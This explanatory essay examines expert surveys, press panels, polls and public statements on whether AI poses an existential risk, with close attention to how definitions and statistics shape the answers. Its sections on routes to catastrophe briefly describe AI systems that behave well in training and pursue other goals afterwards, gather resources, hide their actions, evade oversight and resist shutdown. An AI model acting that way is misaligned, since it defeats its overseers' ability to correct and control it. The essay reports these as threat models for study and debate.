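# Expert opinion on whether AI poses an existential risk: what surveys in Australia and elsewhere found, and how to read them

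## What the experts are asked, and the terms needed to read their answers

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of comparable severity. Since the early 2010s, researchers, journalists and forecasting institutes have asked specialists how likely they think this is. Most of these specialists are computer scientists, but some are philosophers, social scientists or skilled forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, lists individual answers ranging from 0% to 99.9%.

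Some of that spread is disagreement, and some arises because people use the same term for different things. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find a similar mix in forecasts of when machines will match people at most valuable work. Different definitions explain part of the disagreement, but people in the same organisation who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

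### Why anyone asks experts

An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting houses and fires. A rough version of this method works for some threats to the whole human species. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) notes that humanity has survived asteroids, supervolcanoes and earthquakes for hundreds of thousands of years, so one of them is unlikely to wipe us out in the next hundred. We have no such record for advanced AI, because nobody has lived alongside it for long, and no data can include a past human extinction.

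That leaves argument and informed guesswork. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a large survey by the research group AI Impacts, lists expert judgment as one noisy method among several, alongside extrapolating trends, comparing similar past events and building economic models. The paper argues that AI researchers are in a good position to guess because they know the technology and have watched it progress, though they are not experts in forecasting. Some research teams therefore also recruit superforecasters, who need not know much about AI but have a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. That record does not cover questions about 2100.

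The resulting numbers are personal judgments rather than observed frequencies. Someone who answers "5%" is about as confident that the catastrophe will happen as that they would draw the one red ball from a bag of twenty. Bostrom defends the use of such probabilities with the example of a cave that might hold a hungry lion. If you cannot tell whether it does, the cave is unsafe for the purpose of deciding whether to go in, even if it is in fact empty. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also describe the numbers as subjective in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, and they acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with unprecedented events. A weather forecaster's "70%" is also a judgment, but anyone can check whether it rained on about seven in ten of the days that got that number. Sarma and colleagues point out that there are too few settled cases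 to check forecasts of advanced AI this way.

Very small estimates need extra care because the argument behind them may be wrong. Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million but has a 1% chance of containing a hidden flaw, in which case the risk would be 5%. That possibility adds 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%, which is five hundred times the original estimate. Bostrom uses this reasoning against confident dismissals of risk. It applies equally to estimates close to 100%, which also depend on one line of argument being right.

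### Extinction, disempowerment and catastrophe

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Human extinction is only one of his four classes of existential risk. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in a form that is flawed beyond repair, or reaches it and then permanently ruins its prospects.

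Disempowerment is a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, and many survey teams count it together with extinction. Forecasting panels use "catastrophe" in a narrower sense. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines it as an event in which more than one in ten of the world's people die within five years, or over 800 million of the roughly eight billion now alive. The 1918 influenza pandemic would not qualify, because it killed 50 to 100 million people out of somewhat under two billion.

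Four imagined events show how the terms come apart.

| Event | Catastrophe (over 10% die in five years) | Extinction | Disempowerment | Existential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war kills a fifth of humanity and the survivors rebuild | Yes | No | No | No |
| A human dictatorship takes the whole world for good, without mass killing, and keeps most people in misery | No | No | No, a few people still rule | Yes |
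| AI systems take charge of economies and governments for good, and people live on without a say | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the loss is severe enough |
| An engineered pathogen kills everyone within a year | Yes | Yes | No, nothing takes control | Yes |

The dictatorship example comes from *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023), a philosopher's survey of possible definitions. Greaves also describes the reverse case, extinction without catastrophe. If our descendants evolved so far that biologists classed them as a new species, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but nothing would necessarily have been lost.

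Bostrom distinguishes a war that kills nearly everyone from one that kills everyone, for a reason he borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills 100%. Most people think the difference between the first two is greater, but Parfit thought the difference between the last two was, because only the death of everyone also prevents all future generations from existing. Many people reject that weighting, and some doubt that extinction would be so bad at all, as Greaves notes. A respondent can use the word "existential" correctly without agreeing with Parfit.

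Researchers' definitions differ a good deal. Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues wanted something measurable, so in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* they counted either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Neither the dictatorship in the table nor permanent rule by AI would meet that definition if enough people lived and worked under it. Someone who thinks such rule is far more likely than extinction could therefore give Grace's team a high probability and Rosenberg's team a low one without contradiction.

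"Catastrophic" is a looser term still. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, which gathered the judgments of 272 experts, defines it as more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Its threshold for deaths is about eight hundred times lower than the forecasting panels' threshold. The informal term p(doom) means a person's own probability that AI leads to existential catastrophe. Grey and Segerie observe that some people mean extinction by it, others mean disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and many give no time frame.

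### The routes experts have in mind

The theoretical literature on existential risk from AI focuses mainly on loss of control over advanced systems. Developers can describe what they want only approximately, and a system trained on that description may find a way to satisfy it that nobody intended. A more capable system might also behave well during training and pursue other goals after release. Resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so even a system with ordinary aims and no malice could have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which he argues that people consist of useful resources and depend on many more, so extinction could follow quickly.

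Deliberate misuse means that someone uses an AI to cause harm and the AI does what they want. Grey and Segerie's main examples are help with designing a new pathogen and automated attacks on critical infrastructure. They worry that one motivated person could do what used to take a team of specialists and a large budget. Such an attack could easily be a catastrophe in the panels' sense. Causing extinction would be much harder, because a pathogen would have to reach everyone, including people on remote islands, and a cyberattack would have to kill through the failure of power, water or food supplies.

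War raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. If both sides had weapons that select and strike targets without human approval, a clash could escalate before anyone had time to stop it. Whether an AI-driven war would be existential depends on the aftermath. Greaves gives the example of a nuclear war after which a small population survives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns.

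The last route involves no attack. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues see the danger in several social systems each drifting away from human influence, an argument that also appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Grey and Segerie illustrate it by retelling a story in which a steel company automates its purchasing. Automated suppliers quote a price in seconds and human ones take hours, so within months the company buys only from automated suppliers. Managers cannot review orders at that speed, so the company automates their jobs too. When a government insists on human approval, the industry moves abroad. No one chooses to hand over control, and life may well get more comfortable for a while, but by the end people could not shut the system down without collapse.

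A question can cover all of these routes or only one. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" and others about the same outcome from human inability to control future advanced AI. Loss of control is one way AI advances could lead to that outcome, so a consistent person cannot rate the second scenario as more probable than the first.

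### Kinds of question

Journalists tend to ask for a yes or a no. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (2025), Snoswell, Shafiabady and three other experts answered the title question for The Conversation, a news site written by academics. The format is easy to follow and gives each person room to explain, but there is no agreed threshold for a yes. Two people who both put the risk at 2% can give opposite answers, one saying yes because 2% is alarming when everyone's life is at stake and the other saying no because the catastrophe probably will not happen.

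Asking for a probability removes that ambiguity but raises a new one about the time frame. Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers for the probability that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline, and another group for the probability that this happens "within the next 100 years". For any one person, the first figure must be at least as high as the second, because it also covers everything after the century ends. Adding a deadline changes the substance of the question. A framing effect is a change in answers caused only by a question's wording or format, such as writing "1 in 20" instead of "5%". Framing effects can be large in this field, so Grace and colleagues gave different versions of their questions to randomly chosen groups.

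A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, rather than asking for a probability. The researchers replied in their own words, and Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes sorting the replies by hand into topics. The result is a ranking of concerns. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 10% chance but worries most about disinformation would be counted under disinformation, and the 10% estimate would not be recorded. The choice of topics also affects the results. The team kept "existential risk", "alignment and control" and "disempowerment" separate, although many probability surveys would combine the first and the last.

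A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that something else happens first. Grace and colleagues told participants to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Participants then divided 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe under different speeds of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

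The overall risk is the average of such answers, each weighted by the chance of its condition. Consider two people who agree that the risk is 8% if progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow. If these are the only possibilities, someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance arrives at 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 1%, or 2.75%, while someone who gives it a 75% chance arrives at 6.25%. Their totals differ only because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because a government can learn little from an unconditional probability about whether any action would change it.

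### Averages and missing answers

Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, or arithmetic average, is 20%, which is far from all five answers. If the last person's answer drops from 82% to 12%, the mean falls to 6% and the median stays the same. The median is the better guide to a typical respondent, while the mean also reflects how alarmed the most worried respondents are. Surveys sometimes also report the share of people at or above a threshold, such as the two in five here who answered 10% or more.

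The response rate is the share of invited people who answered. A low rate distorts the averages only if the people who don't reply hold different views from those who do, a problem called non-response bias. For example, a survey might invite 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are worried about extinction and 800 are not. If half of the worried researchers and a tenth of the others reply, the survey collects 100 worried answers and 80 others. The response rate is 18%, and worried people make up 56% of the replies but only 20% of those invited. The bias runs the other way if worried people are less likely to reply. Inviting more people doesn't correct the bias in either case.

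Bostrom and Müller (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, reprint the letter they sent to highly cited AI researchers more than a decade earlier. They warned that the questionnaire would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody answered, and asked researchers to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise was futile or misguided.

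## Panels assembled by the press in Australia and the Nordic countries

A press panel is a quick way to collect expert opinion. An editor picks a few specialists, asks them all one question and prints their replies. In October 2025, The Conversation asked five people at Australian institutions whether AI poses an existential risk. Snoswell and colleagues report that three said no and two said yes. The article's introduction quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who estimates a 10–20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades.

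| Expert | Post | Answer | Where the danger lies | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron Snoswell | Senior research fellow in AI accountability, Queensland University of Technology | No | Poor human choices about building and using AI | Oversight frameworks, better leaders and institutions |
| Sarah Vivienne Bentley | Research scientist in responsible innovation, Data61 (part of CSIRO, the national science agency) | No | The people who wield the tool | More critical thinking, less learned helplessness |
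| Simon Coghlan | Senior lecturer in digital ethics, University of Melbourne | No | Harms AI already does, and climate change | More attention to both |
| Niusha Shafiabady | Associate professor in computational intelligence, Australian Catholic University | Yes | Misuse at scale and eroding human control | Enforceable limits, testing before release, independent evaluation |
| Seyedali Mirjalili | Professor of artificial intelligence, Torrens University Australia | Yes | Military use and pervasive surveillance | Limits on AI in defence, mandatory human oversight |

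Snoswell and Shafiabady disagreed most directly about the technology. Snoswell called current systems "stochastic parrots", a common label for programs that string words together by probability without understanding them. He thought their foundation was brittle, their gains were "incremental and unsustainable" and the approach was inherently limited. Shafiabady agreed that the systems of 2025 fell well short of human-level intelligence, but she saw leading models rapidly gaining general abilities, which she thought made large-scale misuse more likely and human control weaker. She also cited surveys in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction-level outcomes at about 5%, which she called small but not negligible.

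Coghlan saw little evidence that a superintelligent AI able to devastate the world was coming soon. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, predict what text is likely to satisfy a user, and in his view they have no reliable capacity for logical, factual or conceptual understanding. He also worried that talk of superintelligence distracts from more pressing problems.

Bentley argued that any threat from AI is human, because people write the code, fund the development and govern the regulation. Her answer did not depend on how good the models are. She allowed that AI is "perhaps" an existential threat in the sense that it has already changed jobs, teaching and military decisions, but this is a much looser sense of "existential" than Bostrom's.

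Mirjalili reached the opposite answer from nearly the same premise. He worries more that people will use AI to destroy civilisation than that AI will take over by itself, and he fears an arms race that could end in an AI-driven world war. He and Bentley differ mainly on whether harm that people do with AI counts as a danger from AI. Nuclear weapons also do nothing until someone builds and launches them, yet few people conclude that they pose no threat. Bentley could reply that her point is about responsibility, because talking about AI as though it came from outer space makes us forget that we can still decide how to build it. But that is an argument for regulating AI, which Mirjalili also supports.

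The experts who answered no were also considering a shorter period than those who answered yes. Snoswell was judging the technology of the time and granted that a future approach could change his assessment, and Coghlan accepted that nobody can rule out a breakthrough. Shafiabady's 5% refers to the whole century. Because The Conversation set no deadline, someone could agree with Coghlan about the next few years and still accept Shafiabady's estimate for the century.

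### The limits of language models, a year later

Two of the "no" answers were based on what language models could not do in 2025, but AI can now do some of those things. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW Sydney, noted in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* that by September 2026 AI had solved one of the seven most challenging problems in mathematics. Nobody had solved it before, so the AI could not have copied an existing solution.

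That is hard to reconcile with Snoswell's claim that the foundation of such systems is incompatible with reasoned thought. A program that only imitated the look of mathematics would be very unlikely to produce a correct solution. Someone can still deny that the program understands mathematics in a richer sense, but the answer to the question about extinction depends on what AI systems can do. Snoswell's forecast that the gains were unsustainable has also been wrong so far.

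Coghlan's claim is easier to defend because he said "reliable". Mathematics is an unusually easy setting in which to test logical ability, since anyone with the training can check a proof step by step and discard failed attempts until one works. There is no comparable way to filter out false statements about history or a patient's symptoms. Walsh similarly argued that current models are very good at particular problems, but that this does not make them more intelligent than people in every domain, and that superintelligence is "perhaps some distance away". But he added that AI was apparently getting closer to solving other famous problems, and that readers might find this less comforting.

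None of this settles whether AI could cause extinction. Coghlan reasoned that no such danger is near because no superintelligence is near. If that premise is wrong, his argument fails, but that alone doesn't show that AI poses an existential risk. The risk depends on both the chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Suppose the mathematical results raise two people's estimates of the chance that it arrives from 20% to 80%. If the first thinks such AI would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, her estimate of the total risk rises from 0.2% to 0.8%. If the second thinks that chance would be 20%, his rises from 4% to 16%. Both estimates have quadrupled, but they still differ by a factor of twenty.

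The second factor depends on abilities that a proof barely demonstrates. To escape human control, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, so AI may be getting closer to these abilities too.

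Walsh doubts that even a superintelligence would have the power to carry out its plans. In response to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips, he argues that the factories would need planning permission, interest groups would go to court and activists would block the bulldozers. This argument works well for an AI that acts openly and slowly, but less well for one that hides its intentions or whose owners run the government that grants the permission.

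Walsh thinks a new bioweapon is a more probable route to human extinction than paperclips. In a piece that the Singapore broadcaster CNA published as *How would AI kill all humans?*, he describes how Stanford researchers used a genetic AI model to create 16 new viruses. They sent the sequences to a mail-order laboratory, which returned the viruses in test tubes. The experiment cost at most a couple of hundred thousand dollars. This route may not need superintelligence if a person intends the harm, so the limits of chatbots were a weak argument against it in 2025 and still are.

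### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Coghlan's list of neglected harms includes biased automated decisions, job displacement and copyright infringement. He added that a focus on superintelligence could also distract from climate change, which AI's energy use may worsen. A *Nature* editorial made a similar complaint in 2023, before the panel, urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on public risk assessment, examines the editorial at length. Others think the two concerns can coexist without taking resources from each other. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out both positions.

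Experiments can test the part of this dispute that concerns what ordinary people worry about. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Three groups read five news headlines with short lead texts, one group only about existential threats, another only about immediate harms and the third only about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the comparison. Participants then rated, among other things, what AI is capable of causing, how likely each outcome is within ten years and how much it would matter.

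In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised concern about immediate harms rather than lowering it, as the distraction argument implies they should. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28, and ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18.

The second experiment produced the best evidence for Coghlan's side. On a ten-point scale, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42, but they also raised the rated likelihood of those harms by 0.36. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of 69 tests would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if none of the effects were real. After a correction for this, the fall in impact narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.051) and the rise in likelihood was well short of it (p = 0.37). The third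 experiment, with 4,800 Americans, found no significant effect on either rating. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones throughout.

Coghlan could fairly answer that he was thinking of governments, newspapers and research funders. The experiments could not detect the trade-off facing a minister who has time for only one AI bill, because people filling in an online questionnaire don't face it. They also recorded reactions to five headlines, whereas real readers see such coverage for months, and none of the three main outcomes concerned climate change. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones, and her data support that limited claim.

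Extinction may draw less attention than other worries about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health than when it is about extinction. They work for campaign, communications and policy organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a reason to look for effective messages, but no obvious reason to favour a particular one. In September 2026, when warnings of extinction were all over the news, a Swedish business paper asked its readers about AI in their companies and what worried them. Just over 400 replied, and three mentioned the end of humanity, according to Dagens PS's *AI kommer inte döda oss* ("AI will not kill us"). The poll was unscientific, and three in four respondents were owners, board members or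 chief executives, so they may have been thinking only of their companies.

### What five people can tell us about Australian experts

Startup Daily republished the panel as *We asked 5 experts if AI is an existential risk* (2025), and its headline adds that "60% said no". The percentage makes the answers of five people sound like survey results, and it would have been equally accurate to report that 40% said yes.

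Even if The Conversation had chosen its five experts at random from all AI experts in Australia, three noes out of five would tell us very little about the share of all those experts who would say no. The 95% interval for that share runs from about 15% to 95%. If only 15% would say no, a random five would still include three or more noes about one time in forty, and if 95% would, it would include three or fewer about as often. Any share between those two is reasonably consistent with the panel's answers.

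A somewhat larger panel still leaves much uncertainty. ScienceAlert's *Here's why AI is not an existential threat to humanity* reports an "82 percent consensus" among 11 experts, which must mean that nine of them agreed. The same calculation gives an interval from 48% to 98%, so the result is compatible with a nearly even split.

These intervals also assume random selection, but editors choose panellists who are available, who can write for a general audience and perhaps who will disagree with each other. An editor who wants a lively mix will get something close to an even split whatever the profession as a whole thinks. Universities also influence which experts journalists hear from. When technology leaders signed the 2023 extinction statement, Monash University's *Monash expert* (2023) offered journalists a comment from Geoff Webb, who described both the many risks of AI and its benefits.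 RMIT's *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction* offered one from Matt Duckham, who called the statement "an astonishing overreaction" and the technology "just statistical models". Readers would have got a rather different idea of Australian opinion depending on which comment a reporter used.

Job titles are also weak evidence that people closer to the technology are more afraid of it. Shafiabady and Mirjalili, who said yes, hold technical posts, and the three who said no work in accountability, responsible innovation and ethics. But two yeses can fall among five people in ten different ways, so even if job and opinion were unrelated, both would land on the two technical posts one time in ten.

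The groups are also less distinct than the titles suggest. Snoswell and colleagues say Mirjalili's chair is in a Faculty of Business and Hospitality. Snoswell had been on a team that developed ways to measure the moral competence of AI agents, in a completed project with OpenAI funding. That work sounds at least as technical as many jobs in computing.

### Other evidence from Australia

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of what Australian AI academics think about existential risk. Australia does have a series of joint letters and some surveys that asked other questions.

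The campaign group Australians for AI Safety organised a letter in July 2023. Greg Sadler, speaking for the group in a release carried by Medianet (2023), said the signatories were not alarmists and complained that the government would not recognise potential catastrophic or existential risks. In 2024, more than 40 Australian AI experts made a joint submission to a parliamentary inquiry, according to Medianet (2024). By May 2025 the group had gathered hundreds of signatures for a letter to the new industry minister, but the signatories included public figures and concerned citizens as well as experts, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025).

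A letter lists only the people who agree with it, and nobody knows how many others read it and declined to sign. The 2025 letter is also limited as evidence about extinction because it asked for an AI Safety Institute and an AI Act with mandatory guardrails for high-risk systems. The organisers set out both requests in *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*. Someone who shares Snoswell's view that better oversight is the answer could sign that letter without worrying about extinction. The government has since set up the institute, and *AI safety science*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes its work.

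The surveys of specialists covered policy. Late in 2025 the charity Good Ancestors polled 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy about the coming institute. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports that they were excited about it but worried that bureaucracy would deter good recruits. In an earlier exercise, 64 experts in AI and governance assessed five threats to Australia. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* explains that these included agents that pursue goals their users never set, and the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reports that 86% of the experts judged the government's measures against open-weight misuse inadequate, and 80% said the same about its measures against unauthorised actions by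 agents. An expert can think a law inadequate against fraud or cyberattacks and still put the risk of extinction near zero.

The largest study with Australian authors, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gathered the views of 272 experts, but the experts were international. Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's views. The experts rated 24 risks over the five years to 2030. They gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nothing changes. With practical countermeasures in place, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

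Those alarming numbers barely conflict with the answers of a panel in which most people said no. In the Delphi study, a financial loss of more than $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, and one severe hurricane can cost that much. A global collapse of democracy and civil rights also counts, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). Coghlan wants people to take harms such as job displacement more seriously, so he could accept a 10% chance of mass unemployment on that scale and still answer no to The Conversation.

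### Fifty answers in Svenska Dagbladet

In November 2026, the Swedish daily Svenska Dagbladet put a more precise question to a larger group, asking 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Because the question defined the risk and set a deadline, respondents could not interpret it in different ways, as Bentley and Mirjalili did. The news service Omni summarised the results in *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* ("Researchers are split over the risk of a possible AI catastrophe").

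The highest answers came from three professors of mathematics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, who put the risk at 60–80%. If the danger were the same every year, a 70% risk by 2050 would mean about 5% a year from now. Hinton's estimate of 10–20% is far lower even though it covers a slightly longer period, but it refers only to extinction, while the Swedish question also included permanent loss of control.

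Omni does not name the three. Olle Häggström, a Chalmers mathematician who has argued publicly that the risk is high, may or may not be among them. His university profile, Chalmers' *Olle Häggström*, describes him as a probability theorist who has shifted much of his attention to existential risk and AI safety. Häggström (2026), in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, calls AI the greatest single risk factor for the rest of this decade. In a 2023 magazine article hosted on Issuu, he argued that there is no going back once machines reach general intelligence, and that if people have not learned to control them by then, the machines could become autonomous and take our place at the top of the food chain. He thought general intelligence would most likely arrive within a decade, or even the next year.

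His colleague Moa Johansson, an associate professor of data science and AI at Chalmers, co-wrote a newspaper article accusing him of scaremongering, and said that ChatGPT was impressive but nowhere near general intelligence. In this case the AI specialist was the sceptic, the reverse of the pattern the Australian job titles seemed to show.

Three mathematicians at one university may well have discussed the subject with each other. If so, their answers are weaker evidence than three similar answers from people who had never met. Three high answers can also raise the mean considerably. If the other 47 respondents had all said 2%, the median would be 2%, but three answers of 70% would lift the mean to about 6%. Omni does not report the median, the mean or the number of people in each camp, so we cannot tell from the poll what a typical Nordic expert thinks.

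Other respondents called the risk low and the evidence for an AI catastrophe very weak. Fredrik Heintz, a professor of computer science at Linköping University, had said something similar on Swedish television in September, calling the threat to humanity low but impossible to rule out. According to Dagens PS's *Svensk professor om AI-risken*, he does not expect AI to keep improving as fast as it has, but he is uneasy about how unpredictable some models are and wants outsiders to evaluate them. He could have answered either yes or no if a panel had offered only those options.

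Saying that the evidence for a risk is weak is different from saying that the risk is low. Weak evidence suggests low risk only if a real danger would have produced strong evidence by now. That is a fair assumption about a drug after years of use. It is much less clear for AI systems that nobody has built yet, because the evidence about them would be thin whether or not they were going to be safe. The lack of strong evidence is still somewhat reassuring to someone who expects danger to grow gradually, with smaller accidents before any large one, but not to someone who expects a system to behave well until it is strong enough to do otherwise.

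A third group told Svenska Dagbladet that far too little is known for anyone to give an estimate. They may be the most candid people in the poll, but they are easy to miscount. A reader who sees that three professors out of 50 are alarmed may assume that the other 47 are calm, when some of them said only that they don't know. Leaving them out of the average causes a different error. In the example above, if 20 of the 47 had declined to answer, the mean of the remaining 30 answers would be almost 9% instead of 6%, even though nobody had become more worried.

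## Public statements, petitions and personal estimates

Some experts volunteer their views on extinction risk from AI by signing a joint statement or giving their own estimate in a post or an interview.

The best-known joint statement is a single sentence released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award for computer science, and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google. The organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, notes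 that no executives from Meta signed.

The organisers deliberately kept the statement to one sentence. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that they wanted to open up discussion. The brevity probably attracted signatures, but it also makes each signature less informative, because the sentence contains no probability, deadline or policy. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% could both sign, since even a 1% chance of everyone dying is a good reason to make preventing it a priority.

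### A request for tools to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of companies that build the most capable AI models signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They argue that leading companies may be close to automating AI research, which could push AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They say society might then need to slow development to gain time, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

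Signing the statement is not a request for a pause, since someone can want safeguards on AI without wanting to stop its development now. The statement also doesn't mention extinction, so a signature is only indirect evidence of what the signatory thinks about that risk.

Amodei signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so Meta was now represented. Some signatories added personal comments, which show how much their reasons differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in a "deadly race" and has to coordinate to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote only that if AI will change the world as much as electricity did, we had better be deliberate about introducing it. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is absurd could still agree with Weidinger's comment.

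### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings that Coxon and eight others posted within about three days.

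Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believe matters more here than his resignation, because other insiders can confirm or deny it. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called his view a common sentiment among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was less definite, saying he didn't know his probability of literal extinction but found the pace of development terrifying. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that Coxon thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes well, but that employees at OpenAI had not fully recognised them.

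Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), made headlines by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he was giving his personal view, not the company's, and that he considers the risk from current models low.

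NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that the BBC asked Hinton about the figure the next day. He called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and thought it would be very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%, but he also said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, complained that Hinton's number was not based on science or research. DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* ("Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang") reports Hinton's reply that he was not predicting anything, but wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He compared the risk to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into.

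Later that month, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published video interviews with current and former employees of the leading companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers say companies rush self-improving systems, ignoring potentially disastrous risks* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, as Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports.

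Journalists and bloggers collect such p(doom) figures into lists. The list below adds two researchers from outside the Palisade interviews. Alex Turner's figure comes from Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, and Paul Christiano's from Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026).

| Person | Work | Estimate | Outcome |
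|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Formerly Google | 10–20% | Human extinction within the next few decades |
| Alex Turner | Formerly Google DeepMind | 25% | "Doom" |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction |
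| Paul Christiano | OpenAI Foundation board, formerly head of safety at the US government's main AI agency | About 50% | AI takeover, if we build AI as fast and as easily as we can |

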